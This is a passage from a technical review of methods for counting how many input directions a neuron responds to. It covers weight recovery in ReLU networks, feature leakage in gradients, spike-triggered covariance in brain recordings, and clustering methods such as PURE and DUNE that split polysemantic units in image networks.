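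Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, recovered weights using only the network's outputs, from which their method locates the places where the gradient jumps. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat and runs through the whole input space. A later unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier unit, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two. They tested untrained networks and networks trained on MNIST or on 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. They matched recovered neurons to real ones, scaled the weight vectors to length one and computed the relative error. The error was extremely small for the first layer of networks with two to four layers, averaged over 5 runs for MNIST and 40 for the others. It was also very small for the second layer of two-layer networks, averaged over 4 runs.

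A small fraction of second-layer weights sometimes stayed unidentified. One possible cause is an upstream unit that is always off when the neuron is on. The weight between them then has no effect on the output, so no set of queries could determine it. A count of effective input directions should exclude such a unit even though its weight is not zero.

Later theorems show that recovery is possible in principle for a wider class of networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a network identifiable if its function determines all its weights, apart from the order of neurons within a layer and the scale of each neuron. They prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has identifiable networks, and that these remain identifiable after any small enough change to the weights. They also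 construct networks that are not identifiable even though the same function could not be computed with any neuron removed. The theorem does not give the proportion of trained networks that are identifiable.

For smooth activation functions, recovery relies on the second derivatives described earlier. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, first use gradients to find the subspace that the weight vectors span, then take second derivatives only within it to separate the vectors. With 20 weight vectors in 1,000 input dimensions, this cuts the number of distinct second derivatives at each point from 500,500 to 210. This method also requires at least as many input dimensions as units.

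Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, got past that limit for two-layer networks with random weights and a known number of units. They used second derivatives, to which each unit contributes a matrix aᵢaᵢᵀ. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so about d²/2 units can have linearly independent matrices, whereas gradients span at most d dimensions. In simulations, recovery worked up to about d²/2 units. With d(d + 1)/2 units, the matrices span the whole space and every direction looks like a weight vector. Three detectors in a plane already reach this number, because d(d + 1)/2 is 3 when d is 2. Clustering separated the three detectors in the earlier example only because no two were ever on together.

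### Assumptions that fail in a transformer

Interpretability researchers usually have the model's weights and don't need to reconstruct them. The theorems are still useful to them because they give conditions under which gradients or second derivatives contain enough information to separate the detectors upstream of a neuron. Transformers break several of these conditions.

The method based on jumps needs a gradient that is constant within each region, which smooth activation functions, normalization and attention rule out. Rolnick and Körding expect their method to work with skip connections after some changes, but the bend then depends on every path between two units, so one has to work backwards from the nearest layer.

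The input directions also cannot be linearly independent, because GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream. The theorem for networks with more units than dimensions does not apply, because it covers only a single hidden layer with random weights. With more hidden layers, the vectors that make up the second derivatives change with the input. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) calls these vectors entangled weights and samples points close to one chosen input, where the vectors change little. Pooling second derivatives from unrelated contexts would mix different sets of vectors.

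The algorithms also choose their own inputs, such as two points on either side of a boundary, but text produces only a limited set of residual stream vectors. A researcher can insert any vector into the stream, but a vector halfway between two real ones may activate detectors in combinations that no text would. Restricting the inputs changes what can be identified. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, derive separate conditions for recovering a two-layer network from a bounded part of the input space.

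### Feature leakage

Another way to know the right answer in advance is to control which part of an input matters. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) does this with BlockMNIST, a set of images that each consist of a signal block and a null block, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the image's class. The null block contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the class.

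Standard networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained control networks on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. They concluded that a gradient can highlight places where the signal appears in other images, and called this feature leakage.

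The gradient can be correct even when there is leakage. It measures how sensitive the network's score is to changes in the input, and adding part of a digit to the null block could change the score even though the lines there don't decide the class. Leakage also appeared with occlusion, a method that covers patches of the image and uses no gradients.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage affects a count. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and the other nine are 0. The class is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. A network can get every answer right by adding up the first five coordinates, and its gradient then has five equal entries on every input. Shah and colleagues prove that, with an infinitely wide hidden layer, a network of this kind is among those that keep the two classes as far apart as possible for weights of a given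 size. In their proof, all the hidden weight vectors lie on a single line, so the gradients have rank 1 although the signal can appear in five places. A trained ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five coordinates.

The same thing can happen to a neuron with separate upstream detectors, if those detectors stay active when their triggers are absent. Suppose the neuron computes [x₁ − c]₊ + [x₂ − c]₊, and its input is (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a violin.

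| Threshold c | Gradient for the dog | Gradient for the violin | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| −0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

With the lower threshold, both detectors are always on for these inputs, so each gradient includes the direction of the absent trigger. The neuron is linear over the region that contains both inputs, so a rank of 1 is correct there, but it misses one of the two detectors. Contribution vectors still separate the two, as in the first dog-and-violin example, because the absent trigger is zero. In BlockMNIST the null block isn't empty, and the leakage persisted with integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores back through the network.

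Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered within a size limit to cause as large an error as possible, largely removed the leakage. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit on BlockMNIST and, on the ten-coordinate data, only the coordinate that carried the signal in each input. On the ten-coordinate data, the adversarially trained network's gradients therefore span about five dimensions and the standard network's about one, although both networks learned the same task from the same data and classify every test input correctly.

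Ordinary photographs have no known signal block, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test on them. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, kept only the highest or the lowest ranked, and trained new networks on what was left. In both image collections they used to test standard ResNets, a common type of image network, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy than the highest-ranked when less than about 40% were kept. For adversarially trained ResNets, the highest-ranked pixels did better. The test assumes that the new networks rely on the same features as the old ones, and it ranks pixels but does not count directions.

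### Planted low-dimensional functions

Tansley and colleagues tested the neural feature ansatz on target functions that depended on a known number of input directions. The inputs had 20 coordinates, drawn uniformly between −½ and ½, and the target was a weighted sum of ReLU units whose weight vectors spanned 2, 5 or 20 dimensions. The networks had two to five linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer and were trained on 2,048 examples. The score was the cosine similarity between WᵀW for the first layer and the gradient outer-product matrix of the linear part, raised to the predicted power. The table gives the range of scores across depths and training algorithms for noiseless targets.

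| Planted rank | All strengths of weight decay | Strongest weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.83 to 1.00, with two failed runs | 0.93 to 1.00 |

These scores compare a network's weights with its own gradients, so a high score does not mean that either matches the planted directions. Scores still reached 1.00 for the rank-20 function, which has no smaller subspace to find. In the earlier five-layer example, the similarity was high even before training.

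In a further experiment, Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on the rank-5 target, using 2,048 or 8,192 examples. They compared the singular values of WᵀW, where W is the trained weights, with those of the target's gradient outer-product matrix. The weights reproduced the target's low-rank structure at every depth, more accurately with the larger sample. This is evidence that the networks learned the right number of dimensions, but they could still have learned the wrong ones, because singular values contain no information about direction.

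One could score the subspace itself by projecting the planted subspace's unit vectors onto the estimated subspace and averaging the squared lengths of the projections. This score is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0.25 for a random five-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space.

None of these experiments clusters a single neuron's gradients, or measures their rank, and then compares the result with a planted number of read directions. A direct test could place a chosen number of detectors upstream of one neuron and vary how often each is on, the angles between them, and whether they switch off when their triggers are absent. It would need to score missed and spurious directions separately, because they cancel out in the total count. A small transformer with hand-written weights would extend the test to include attention and normalization.

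## Counting filters in models of brain neurons

Neuroscientists have asked for decades how many input directions a neuron in the brain responds to. They call each direction a filter. Unlike researchers who plant the directions in an artificial network, they cannot look up the right answer. They have neither the neuron's weights nor its gradients, only a record of the stimuli that came before its spikes, the electrical pulses it uses to signal.

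*Features and dimensions* (Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, 2005) describes the problem for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. Even if only two light receptors matter, it takes about 100 numbers to describe the recent light that could affect the neuron, and no experiment could map an arbitrary function of that many variables. But a standard model of motion detection depends on only four weighted sums of those numbers, so one can look for the few dimensions that matter. This is the multi-index model, with the neuron's firing rate as the output.

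### Spike-triggered covariance

Spike-triggered covariance finds these dimensions without computing a gradient. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, explain the calculation. The experimenter shows random stimuli and saves the stretch of stimulus before each spike as a vector s. The average of these vectors, A, is the spike-triggered average. It recovers the filter of a neuron that has only one and prefers one sign of it. If the neuron responds equally to a pattern and its negative, the two cancel and A is close to zero. The covariance does not cancel:

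C = 1/(N − 1) × sum over spikes of (sₙ − A)(sₙ − A)ᵀ,

where N is the number of spikes. If the stimuli are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, C has an eigenvalue of 1 for each direction the neuron ignores. An eigenvalue above 1 usually means that large values along that direction, positive or negative, make the neuron fire. One below 1 usually means that they suppress it.

For example, a common model of a "complex" cell in the visual cortex has a firing rate proportional to x₁² + x₂². The variance of the spike-triggered stimuli along x₁ is the average of x₁²(x₁² + x₂²) divided by the average of x₁² + x₂², which is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The same holds for x₂, so two eigenvalues are 2 and the rest are 1.

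The method has a close relation to gradients. For these Gaussian stimuli and a smooth firing rate f, integration by parts gives, with unlimited data,

A = (average ∇f) / (average f),
C = I + (average H) / (average f) − AAᵀ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Spike-triggered analysis therefore depends on the average slope and the average curvature, both of which can cancel, unlike the squared slopes in the gradient outer-product matrix. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, point out one such blind spot. If the firing rate rises exponentially along a direction, the variance there does not change and the eigenvalue stays at 1. The usual remedy is to add A to the list of filters, since the average does shift in that case.

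With a limited number of spikes, the eigenvalues of directions the neuron ignores scatter around 1. To test which eigenvalues differ from 1 by more than chance, Schwartz and colleagues shift the whole spike train in time by a random amount, which breaks its link to the stimulus but preserves the intervals between spikes. They repeat this a thousand times to get a 95% range for the largest and smallest eigenvalues expected by chance. If any real eigenvalue lies outside the range, they accept the direction with the most extreme eigenvalue as a filter, remove that direction from the stimuli and repeat the test on what remains. In one example, the test rejected the hypotheses of zero and two suppressive filters and accepted the hypothesis of four. The angular error of an estimated filter is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of stimulus dimensions and N is the number of spikes, so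 four times as many spikes halve the error.

The baseline of 1 depends on the stimuli being Gaussian. Samengo and Gollisch prove that for any spherically symmetric distribution, the ignored directions still share one eigenvalue, but it need not be 1. In one of their examples it is about 0.8, so someone who compared it with 1 would mistake every ignored direction for a suppressive filter.

Correlated stimuli can hide real filters. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* (Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues, 2013) used Gaussian stimuli with the correlations of natural images, in which overall brightness varies far more than any other pattern. Sampling noise along the brightness direction widened the range of eigenvalues expected by chance so much that the eigenvalues of real filters fell within it. In recordings from 22 salamander retinal cells, a third of the cells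 had no significant filter. Testing the brightness direction separately from the rest increased the number of significant filters in 21 of the 22.

### The count in visual cortex

Standard models give a simple cell in the primary visual cortex one filter and a complex cell two. *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) tested this on 18 simple and 41 complex cells, using flickering patterns of black and white bars. Every simple cell had one to three excitatory filters beyond the expected one, and many complex cells had more than two. Suppressive filters appeared in 41 of the 59 cells. One complex cell had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters.

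To check that the extra filters were real, Rust and colleagues played some of them back to the cells as movies. This complex cell responded strongly to its sixth excitatory filter, as the full model had predicted. The two-filter model had predicted only a weak response.

These counts are lower bounds, because weak filters become statistically significant only with many spikes. Rust and colleagues required at least 50 spikes per stimulus dimension and had 229 on average. An earlier study of complex cells in cats found only two excitatory filters in most cells and no suppressive filters, probably because it recorded fewer spikes.

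The filters also need not correspond to physical parts of the cell's circuit, because the data determine only the subspace that the filters span, as with gradients. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell with ten subunits, arranged as five pairs at different positions. The analysis returned filters that looked like those of a real cell but not like the simulated subunits. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* (2020) describes a method that searches for the subunits themselves by clustering the stimuli that preceded spikes. Cross-validation favoured eight subunits for a complex cell and four for a simple one. Adding another subunit usually split an existing one in two and left the others largely unchanged, so the clustering alone does not show how many subunits to use.

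### The dynamic receptive field

Spike-triggered covariance restricts the choice of stimuli, but a model of the neuron can be differentiated at any stimulus. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues, 2017) derives the Jacobian for vision models that have explicit equations and whose stages each apply linear filters and then a nonlinearity. Keshishian and colleagues instead learned their model from recordings of people listening to speech. Their method has five steps.

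1. Record the responses. Five epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains listened to 30 minutes of stories. The analysis covers 97 sites that responded to speech. Fifty were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary. The signal at each site was the strength of activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which reflects the firing of many neurons near the electrode.

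2. Fit a ReLU convolutional network to each site. Its input is the last 400 milliseconds of sound, as a spectrogram with 32 frequency bands and 40 time steps, or 1,280 numbers. Its output is the predicted response.

3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input at every 10-millisecond step of 40 seconds of new speech. This gives about 4,000 gradients per site. Each is a template in the shape of a spectrogram, which Keshishian and colleagues call a dynamic spectrotemporal receptive field. The hidden layers have no constant terms, so multiplying the template by the sound gives the network's prediction exactly, apart from one constant at the output.

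4. Repeat the fit 20 times, leaving out a different twentieth of the training data each time, and average the 20 gradients at each moment. This is the jackknife method. An entry of the average counts as significant if it has the same sign in at least 19 of the 20 fits, and the rest can be set to zero.

5. Put all the gradients for a site into one matrix and compute its singular values σᵢ. The site's complexity is their sum divided by the largest, Σσᵢ/σ₁.

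The networks predicted the responses better than a single linear filter did at 87 of the 97 sites. The share of variance explained rose by 0.07 on average in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus. Mean complexity was 41.0 in the first region and 59.7 in the second. Across sites, complexity had a correlation of 0.66 with the improvement over the linear filter, which suggests that much of the variation in the gradients helps predict the response.

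A complexity of 41 does not mean 41 filters, because the measure uses singular values. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of the gradient outer-product matrix, and taking square roots makes weak directions count for more. The neuron from the earlier comparison of rank measures, with one direction at 0.9 of the energy and a hundred at 0.001 each, has a participation ratio of 1.23 but a complexity of 4.3. The effect can be larger with 1,280 dimensions, where one strong direction and 1,279 others with singular values 1% as large would give a complexity of 13.8, although the weak directions would hold only 11% of the energy. The measure is therefore better for comparing sites than for counting filters.

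### Gain, timing and shape

Gradients can vary in ways that have nothing to do with detecting different things. Keshishian and colleagues separate three kinds of variation.

Gain change means that the template keeps its pattern but becomes stronger or weaker. It is measured here as the standard deviation of the template's size over time. Gain change alone cannot raise the complexity above 1, because multiples of one vector span a single dimension.

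Temporal hold means the template keeps its pattern but moves to longer delays as time passes, so it stays on the same event in the sound. For a range of delays, Keshishian and colleagues compare the template at one moment with a later one, with and without shifting the later one back. They measure the temporal hold as the longest delay at which the shift significantly improves the match. Temporal hold can greatly inflate the count. If a template consists of a single brief peak, ten different delays give ten orthogonal vectors, and both the rank and the complexity can reach ten even though the site detects one sound.

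Shape change is the variation that remains. To measure it, Keshishian and colleagues shift each template in time to match the average as closely as possible, update the average, and repeat until the shifts settle. They then recompute the complexity.

| Mean over sites | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity before alignment | 41.0 | 59.7 |
| Gain change | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |
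| Temporal hold | 101 ms | 157 ms |
| Shape change (complexity after alignment) | 38.8 | 46.8 |

All the differences between regions are statistically significant except the one in gain change. Alignment reduces the gap in complexity from 18.7 to 8.0, so more than half of the apparent extra variety in the superior temporal gyrus came from templates that moved in time.

Clustering the aligned templates gives much smaller numbers. Keshishian and colleagues used k-means with correlation as the similarity measure, which ignores gain, and chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic. About 85% of sites had a single cluster, the mean was 1.43 and the maximum was 6. A site can have a shape change near 40 and still form one cluster, which suggests that most sites vary around a common template rather than switch between a few distinct ones. In the illustrated examples of sites with two clusters,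 each cluster's template was associated with a different average sound.

### A tuning subspace for single neurons

Each electrode picks up many neurons, so some of the variety at a site could come from neurons with different filters. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* avoids this problem by using recordings from 1,751 single neurons in the auditory cortex of four ferrets. The animals heard thousands of short clips from large sound libraries. For each recording site, the researchers fitted a convolutional network with three initial layers shared by all the neurons there and separate output weights for each neuron. The gradient at each moment has 800 numbers, covering 32 frequency bands over 250 milliseconds.

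They reduced noise by fitting the network eight times, each time leaving out a different eighth of the training data. For each fit, they tried five random sets of starting weights and kept the best result. They then averaged the eight gradients at each moment and applied a shrinkage function to reduce the remaining noise.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, reduced the gradients to a small tuning subspace for each neuron. Three dimensions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Reaching 90% took seven dimensions on average, and between two and eleven for most neurons in the primary auditory cortex.

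The researchers then tested whether those dimensions were enough to predict the neuron's response. They projected each sound onto the subspace and trained a small new network to predict the firing rate from the projections alone. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new sounds, corrected for noise in the recordings.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One linear filter and an output nonlinearity | 0.435 |
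| Tuning subspace (90% of gradient variance) | 0.633 |
| Full convolutional network | 0.650 |

The subspace model kept 97% of the full network's correlation with about 1% of the input dimensions. Cutoffs above or below 90% gave slightly worse predictions, so the choice of 90% has some support beyond convention. Accurate predictions also require the right nonlinear function of the projections, not just the right filters. With a linear combination, the model did no better than the single-filter model. A quadratic combination, which many spike-triggered covariance studies assume, did better than the linear one but worse than the small network.

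Neurons that share a subspace can respond to different sounds within it. On a similarity index where 1 means complete overlap, pairs of neurons from the same site scored 0.50 and pairs from different sites 0.39. The researchers made this comparison using networks fitted to several sites at once, because a network's shared layers could otherwise have made neurons from the same site look alike. The actual responses of neurons from the same site had a median correlation of only 0.092. At one site with 35 neurons, the regions that drove each neuron most strongly together covered most of the shared subspace, and no point was in more than seven of these regions.

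### What carries over to artificial networks

Scaling gradients to length one already separates gain from shape, so that step carries over directly. Timing also has a counterpart in transformers. If a neuron responds to a word that can come two, three or four tokens earlier, its gradient moves between token positions while the direction at the word stays roughly the same. Comparing gradients position by position would count this as several directions. Aligning them on the word first, as Keshishian and colleagues did with sound, would avoid this.

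Checking predictions from the subspace also works for artificial neurons, and methods that use only gradients lack this check. It would show that a direction like that of the rapidly oscillating cosine term described earlier matters little, because leaving it out of the subspace would barely change the predictions. With an artificial neuron, one can skip the second fit and instead replace everything outside the subspace with its average, run the original network, and see whether the neuron's activation stays the same on new inputs. This test is strict because the altered vectors may be unlike any that real text produces.

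The ferret method uses principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the mean gradient first. This can hide a direction that affects the neuron equally in every context. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x₁ + x₂² is (1, 2x₂), which varies only along x₂, so the analysis would miss x₁. The gradient outer-product matrix keeps the mean and finds both directions.

Spike-triggered covariance transfers less easily. One could weight each input by the neuron's activation instead of counting spikes. But residual stream vectors are not Gaussian, and a single coordinate can account for most of their length. That coordinate could hide other directions, as brightness did in the retinal recordings. Using gradients does not require the inputs to follow any particular distribution.

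Refitting has a different purpose in the two fields. In the auditory studies, the jackknife shows how much the fitted model's gradient depends on the training data. The fits can agree and still be wrong, because networks with the same design and mostly the same data can share an error. The ferret networks' median correlation of 0.65 means that they explained about 42% of the variance that sound could account for in a typical neuron. The count omits any direction that affects only the remaining 58%.

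For an artificial neuron, resampling the contexts shows whether a direction depends on a few unusual inputs. A jackknife over fits would have nothing to correct, because the gradient is exact. Retraining the language model would not help either, because the new model may have no corresponding neuron.

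## Clustering what drives neurons in image networks

In an image network, people can often see at a glance whether the pictures that activate a neuron have something in common. This makes it easier to judge whether a cluster is meaningful. Most studies of these networks cluster contribution vectors instead of gradients. A contribution vector records how much each lower-layer unit added to the neuron's activation.

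### PURE

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *PURE*. They assumed, as Bağcı and colleagues later did, that each thing a neuron detects has its own circuit of lower-layer units. Their method separates these circuits in four steps.

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly. A neuron in these networks scans the whole image, so its score for an image is its highest activation at any position.

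2. For each image, compute the contribution of every unit in the layer below, Rᵢ = qᵢ × ∂a/∂qᵢ. Here qᵢ is the activation of unit i and a is the activation of the neuron.

3. Divide the 100 contribution vectors into two clusters with k-means.

4. Treat each cluster centre as a "virtual neuron", and assign any new image to the centre nearest its contribution vector. The network itself does not change.

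Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The layer has 512 neurons in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Some neurons split cleanly, such as one in ResNet-50 that had a cluster of printed letters and a cluster of orcas. Among five neurons picked at random, two had a single theme and two split well. The fifth seemed to have three themes, which two clusters could not separate.

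To score the clusters, they cropped each image to the part that drove the neuron and passed the crop to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP gives similar pictures similar vectors, so in a good split, distances are small within clusters and large between them. By this measure, clustering contributions worked better than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer, which O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It worked almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a vision model they used as an ideal for visual separation. Contributions outperformed activations in all three networks and with up to five clusters.

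One ResNet-101 neuron shows why activations do worse. It responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations. Two photographs can therefore have very different activations even though the neuron responds to the same thing in both. Multiplying by the gradient removes the units that don't affect the neuron. However, the activations come from the neuron's own layer and the contributions from the layer below, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the multiplication rather than the change of layer.

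Both the clusters and the CLIP score can be misleading. Photographs of a single class, such as lacewings, sometimes have such similar contributions that they form their own cluster, in disagreement with CLIP. One neuron responds to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, which seems to be a mistake.

To estimate how many neurons are polysemantic, Dreyer and colleagues ran k-means on the CLIP vectors themselves. The clusters were much more clearly separated for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 than for the rest. But k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contain any. If the vectors were one-dimensional and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, k-means would split them in the middle, and the average distance between two points would be 0.66 within a half and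 1.60 across halves. The gap is smaller in many dimensions but does not vanish, so the count needs a baseline from data without groups. A null-calibrated polysemanticity index is meant to provide one. This problem affects the comparison between contributions and activations less, because that comparison clusters one set of vectors and computes the score from another.

### Contribution vectors and gradients

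Suppose the lower layer feeds the neuron directly. The contribution vector then has the entries wᵢqᵢ. Since w is the same on every image, everything that varies comes from q, the activations of the lower layer. For two images with activations q and q′, the dot product of the contribution vectors is

c · c′ = sum of wᵢ²qᵢq′ᵢ.

This is the dot product of the activations with each unit weighted by wᵢ², so the sign of a weight makes no difference. Clustering contribution vectors therefore groups images by their lower-layer activations, with more emphasis on units with larger weights in magnitude.

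Clusters can therefore appear even when a neuron has only one read direction, as the dog-and-violin neuron does at its own input. They correctly reflect where the activation came from, but they do not show that the neuron treats dogs and violins differently.

Clustering contributions can give the same groups as clustering gradients taken one layer further back, at the vector z that feeds the lower-layer units. If these are ReLU units with weight vectors uᵢ, the gradient at z is the sum of wᵢuᵢ over the units that are on. The contribution vector has nonzero entries for the same units, except any with zero weight wᵢ. The two methods therefore tend to find the same groups when each trigger switches on its own set of units at a steady strength and leaves the others off. The table shows what can happen in other cases, for two units with equal weights and orthogonal directions.

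| Activations of the two units on a pair of images | Cosine between contribution vectors | Cosine between gradients at z |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 0.47 | 1 |
| (4, 0) and (4, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the second row, both units are on for both images, so the gradient is the same and only the contributions differ. In the third row, the second unit is barely on for one of the images, so it contributes almost nothing there, but the gradient still includes its direction at full strength. If u₁ and u₂ are nearly parallel, the gradients at z are almost identical, but the contributions can still form two clusters because they come from different units.

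Comparing the contributions with the gradients at z helps show how the neuron combines its triggers. If the contributions form clusters and the gradients do not, the neuron may be summing its triggers through units that stay active across all the images, or through units that respond to the same direction. If both form the same clusters, the clusters of images activate the neuron through routes that also respond to different changes in z.

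### Giving each concept its own channel

A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of images, but some interpretability methods need a real unit. Feature visualization, for example, generates an image that maximizes a unit's activation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) creates such units by rewriting the weights. The paper uses "channel" to mean a neuron applied at every position of the image.

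They use class labels instead of a clustering algorithm. They count a channel as important to a class if it supplies over 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in more than three quarters of that class's training images. Channels important to at least two classes are candidates. For each of these classes, they average the contribution vectors from the layer below, and they call the channel polysemantic if the averages for two classes have a cosine below 0.5. They chose this cutoff because almost all pairs of classes below it had unrelated meanings in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

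Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two averages have a cosine of 0.47. The second row of the table above has the same cosine, even though its gradients are identical. A cosine this low is evidence that the channel's activation comes from different lower-layer units for clocks and cauliflowers, but the channel may still be equally sensitive to all of them on every image.

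To split a channel, Hesse and colleagues divide the lower-layer units into those that mainly serve the first class, those that mainly serve the second, and those they share. This divides the weight vector into w₁ + w₂ + w_s. One new channel has the weights w₁ + w_s and the other has w₂ + w_s. Since the shared part now occurs twice, a residual channel with the weights w_s is subtracted:

(w₁ + w_s) + (w₂ + w_s) − w_s = w.

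The three channels therefore reproduce the original activation exactly.

Hesse and colleagues tested the split on validation images of the two classes, averaging over all the channels that met their definition. The new channel for the class in the image had 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation, depending on the class. The channel for the other class was slightly negative, at −9% or −21%, and the residual was close to zero. The split therefore also works on new photographs of those classes. The test does not show that a "digital clock" channel responds only to clocks, since a third class might activate it through w₁ or w_s. The method also needs labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

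### DUNE and the number of clusters

DUNE needs no labels and can split a unit into any number of subunits. Bağcı and colleagues cluster contribution vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves scattered points unclustered. Their main experiment splits the 768 outputs of the last MLP layer in a version of DINOv2. Each output is a weighted sum of 3,072 hidden neurons, so its gradient with respect to them is constant, and the clusters come entirely from differences in the hidden neurons' activations.

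The sample is much larger than in PURE. DINOv2 divides an image into patches, and Bağcı and colleagues kept two random patches from each of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images. For each unit, they then took the 400,000 patches with the highest activations, roughly the top sixth of the sample. A cluster must have at least 1,000 members, so a trigger found in fewer than 0.25% of these patches cannot form its own cluster.

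DUNE turns the clusters into subunits by dividing up the original weights, w. If a hidden neuron contributes much more to some clusters than to the others, those clusters' subunits share its weight equally. If there is no clear difference, all the subunits share it. The subunits' weights always add up to w, so DUNE needs no residual channel.

With the subunits in place, DINOv2 classified 84.29% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.3% for the original. Accuracy fell to 77.63% when the layer's output was instead reconstructed by a basic sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features. Any division of the weights that adds up to w gives the same output, so the preserved accuracy is not evidence that DUNE found the right clusters.

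Comparisons with other ways of dividing the weights are more informative. Both measures in the table have a maximum of 100. Coherence is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, measured in DINOv2's own representation. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's activation on new images and a prediction based on a single concept.

| Units | Coherence | Predictability |
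|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Contribution clusters, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Contribution clusters, HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Random splitting barely helps, so the contribution clusters contain information about what activates each unit. The case for HDBSCAN over k-means is weaker, since it does better on one measure but slightly worse on the other. The gains also vary between networks. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but barely changed predictability (18.5 compared with 18.2).

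HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters for each unit, but the result depends on settings that the researcher controls. To compare DUNE with sparse autoencoders of equal size, Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the number of patches or the minimum cluster size until the average number of subunits matched. With a minimum cluster size of 1,000, the average was about eight for 400,000 patches per unit and about four for 60,000. In the smaller sample, where a cluster has to contain at least 1.7% of the patches, 673 of the 768 units were split. The average of eight is therefore not an estimate of how many things a DINOv2 unit detects, although differences between units under the same settings may be meaningful.

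The clusters were fairly stable under fixed settings. In three runs on identical data, matched subunits had an average similarity of 91.7%, including a penalty when the number of subunits differed. The best sparse autoencoder scored 86.9% when trained from different starting weights. The three clustering runs show how repeatable the algorithm is on one sample, but a different set of images could change the clusters.

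A subunit's weight vector is not a separate read direction of the original neuron. In the dog-and-violin example, DUNE would ideally split the neuron's weights (1, 1)/√2 into a dog subunit with weights (1, 0)/√2 and a violin subunit with weights (0, 1)/√2. Moving the input along (1, −1) raises the dog subunit's activation and lowers the violin subunit's by the same amount, so the original neuron's activation does not change. The split separates dog from violin, a distinction lost in the neuron's output, and it depends on the natural axes of the hidden layer.

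The distinction can still be useful for changing what a model does. Bağcı and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They used gradients to find the subunits that supported the answer "yes", set those subunits to zero and had the model caption the image. The table shows how often the new caption no longer mentioned the object, and how many of the other objects from the original caption remained, across 2,955 image-object pairs.

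| Intervention | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units set to zero | 19% | 78% |
| Original units set to minus half their maximum | 55% | 41% |
| DUNE subunits set to zero | 69% | 56% |

Intervening on the subunits did better on both counts than the stronger intervention on the original units. This is evidence that at least some clusters separate things that matter to the rest of the model. It does not verify individual clusters, because each intervention changed many subunits at once.

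### The polytope lens

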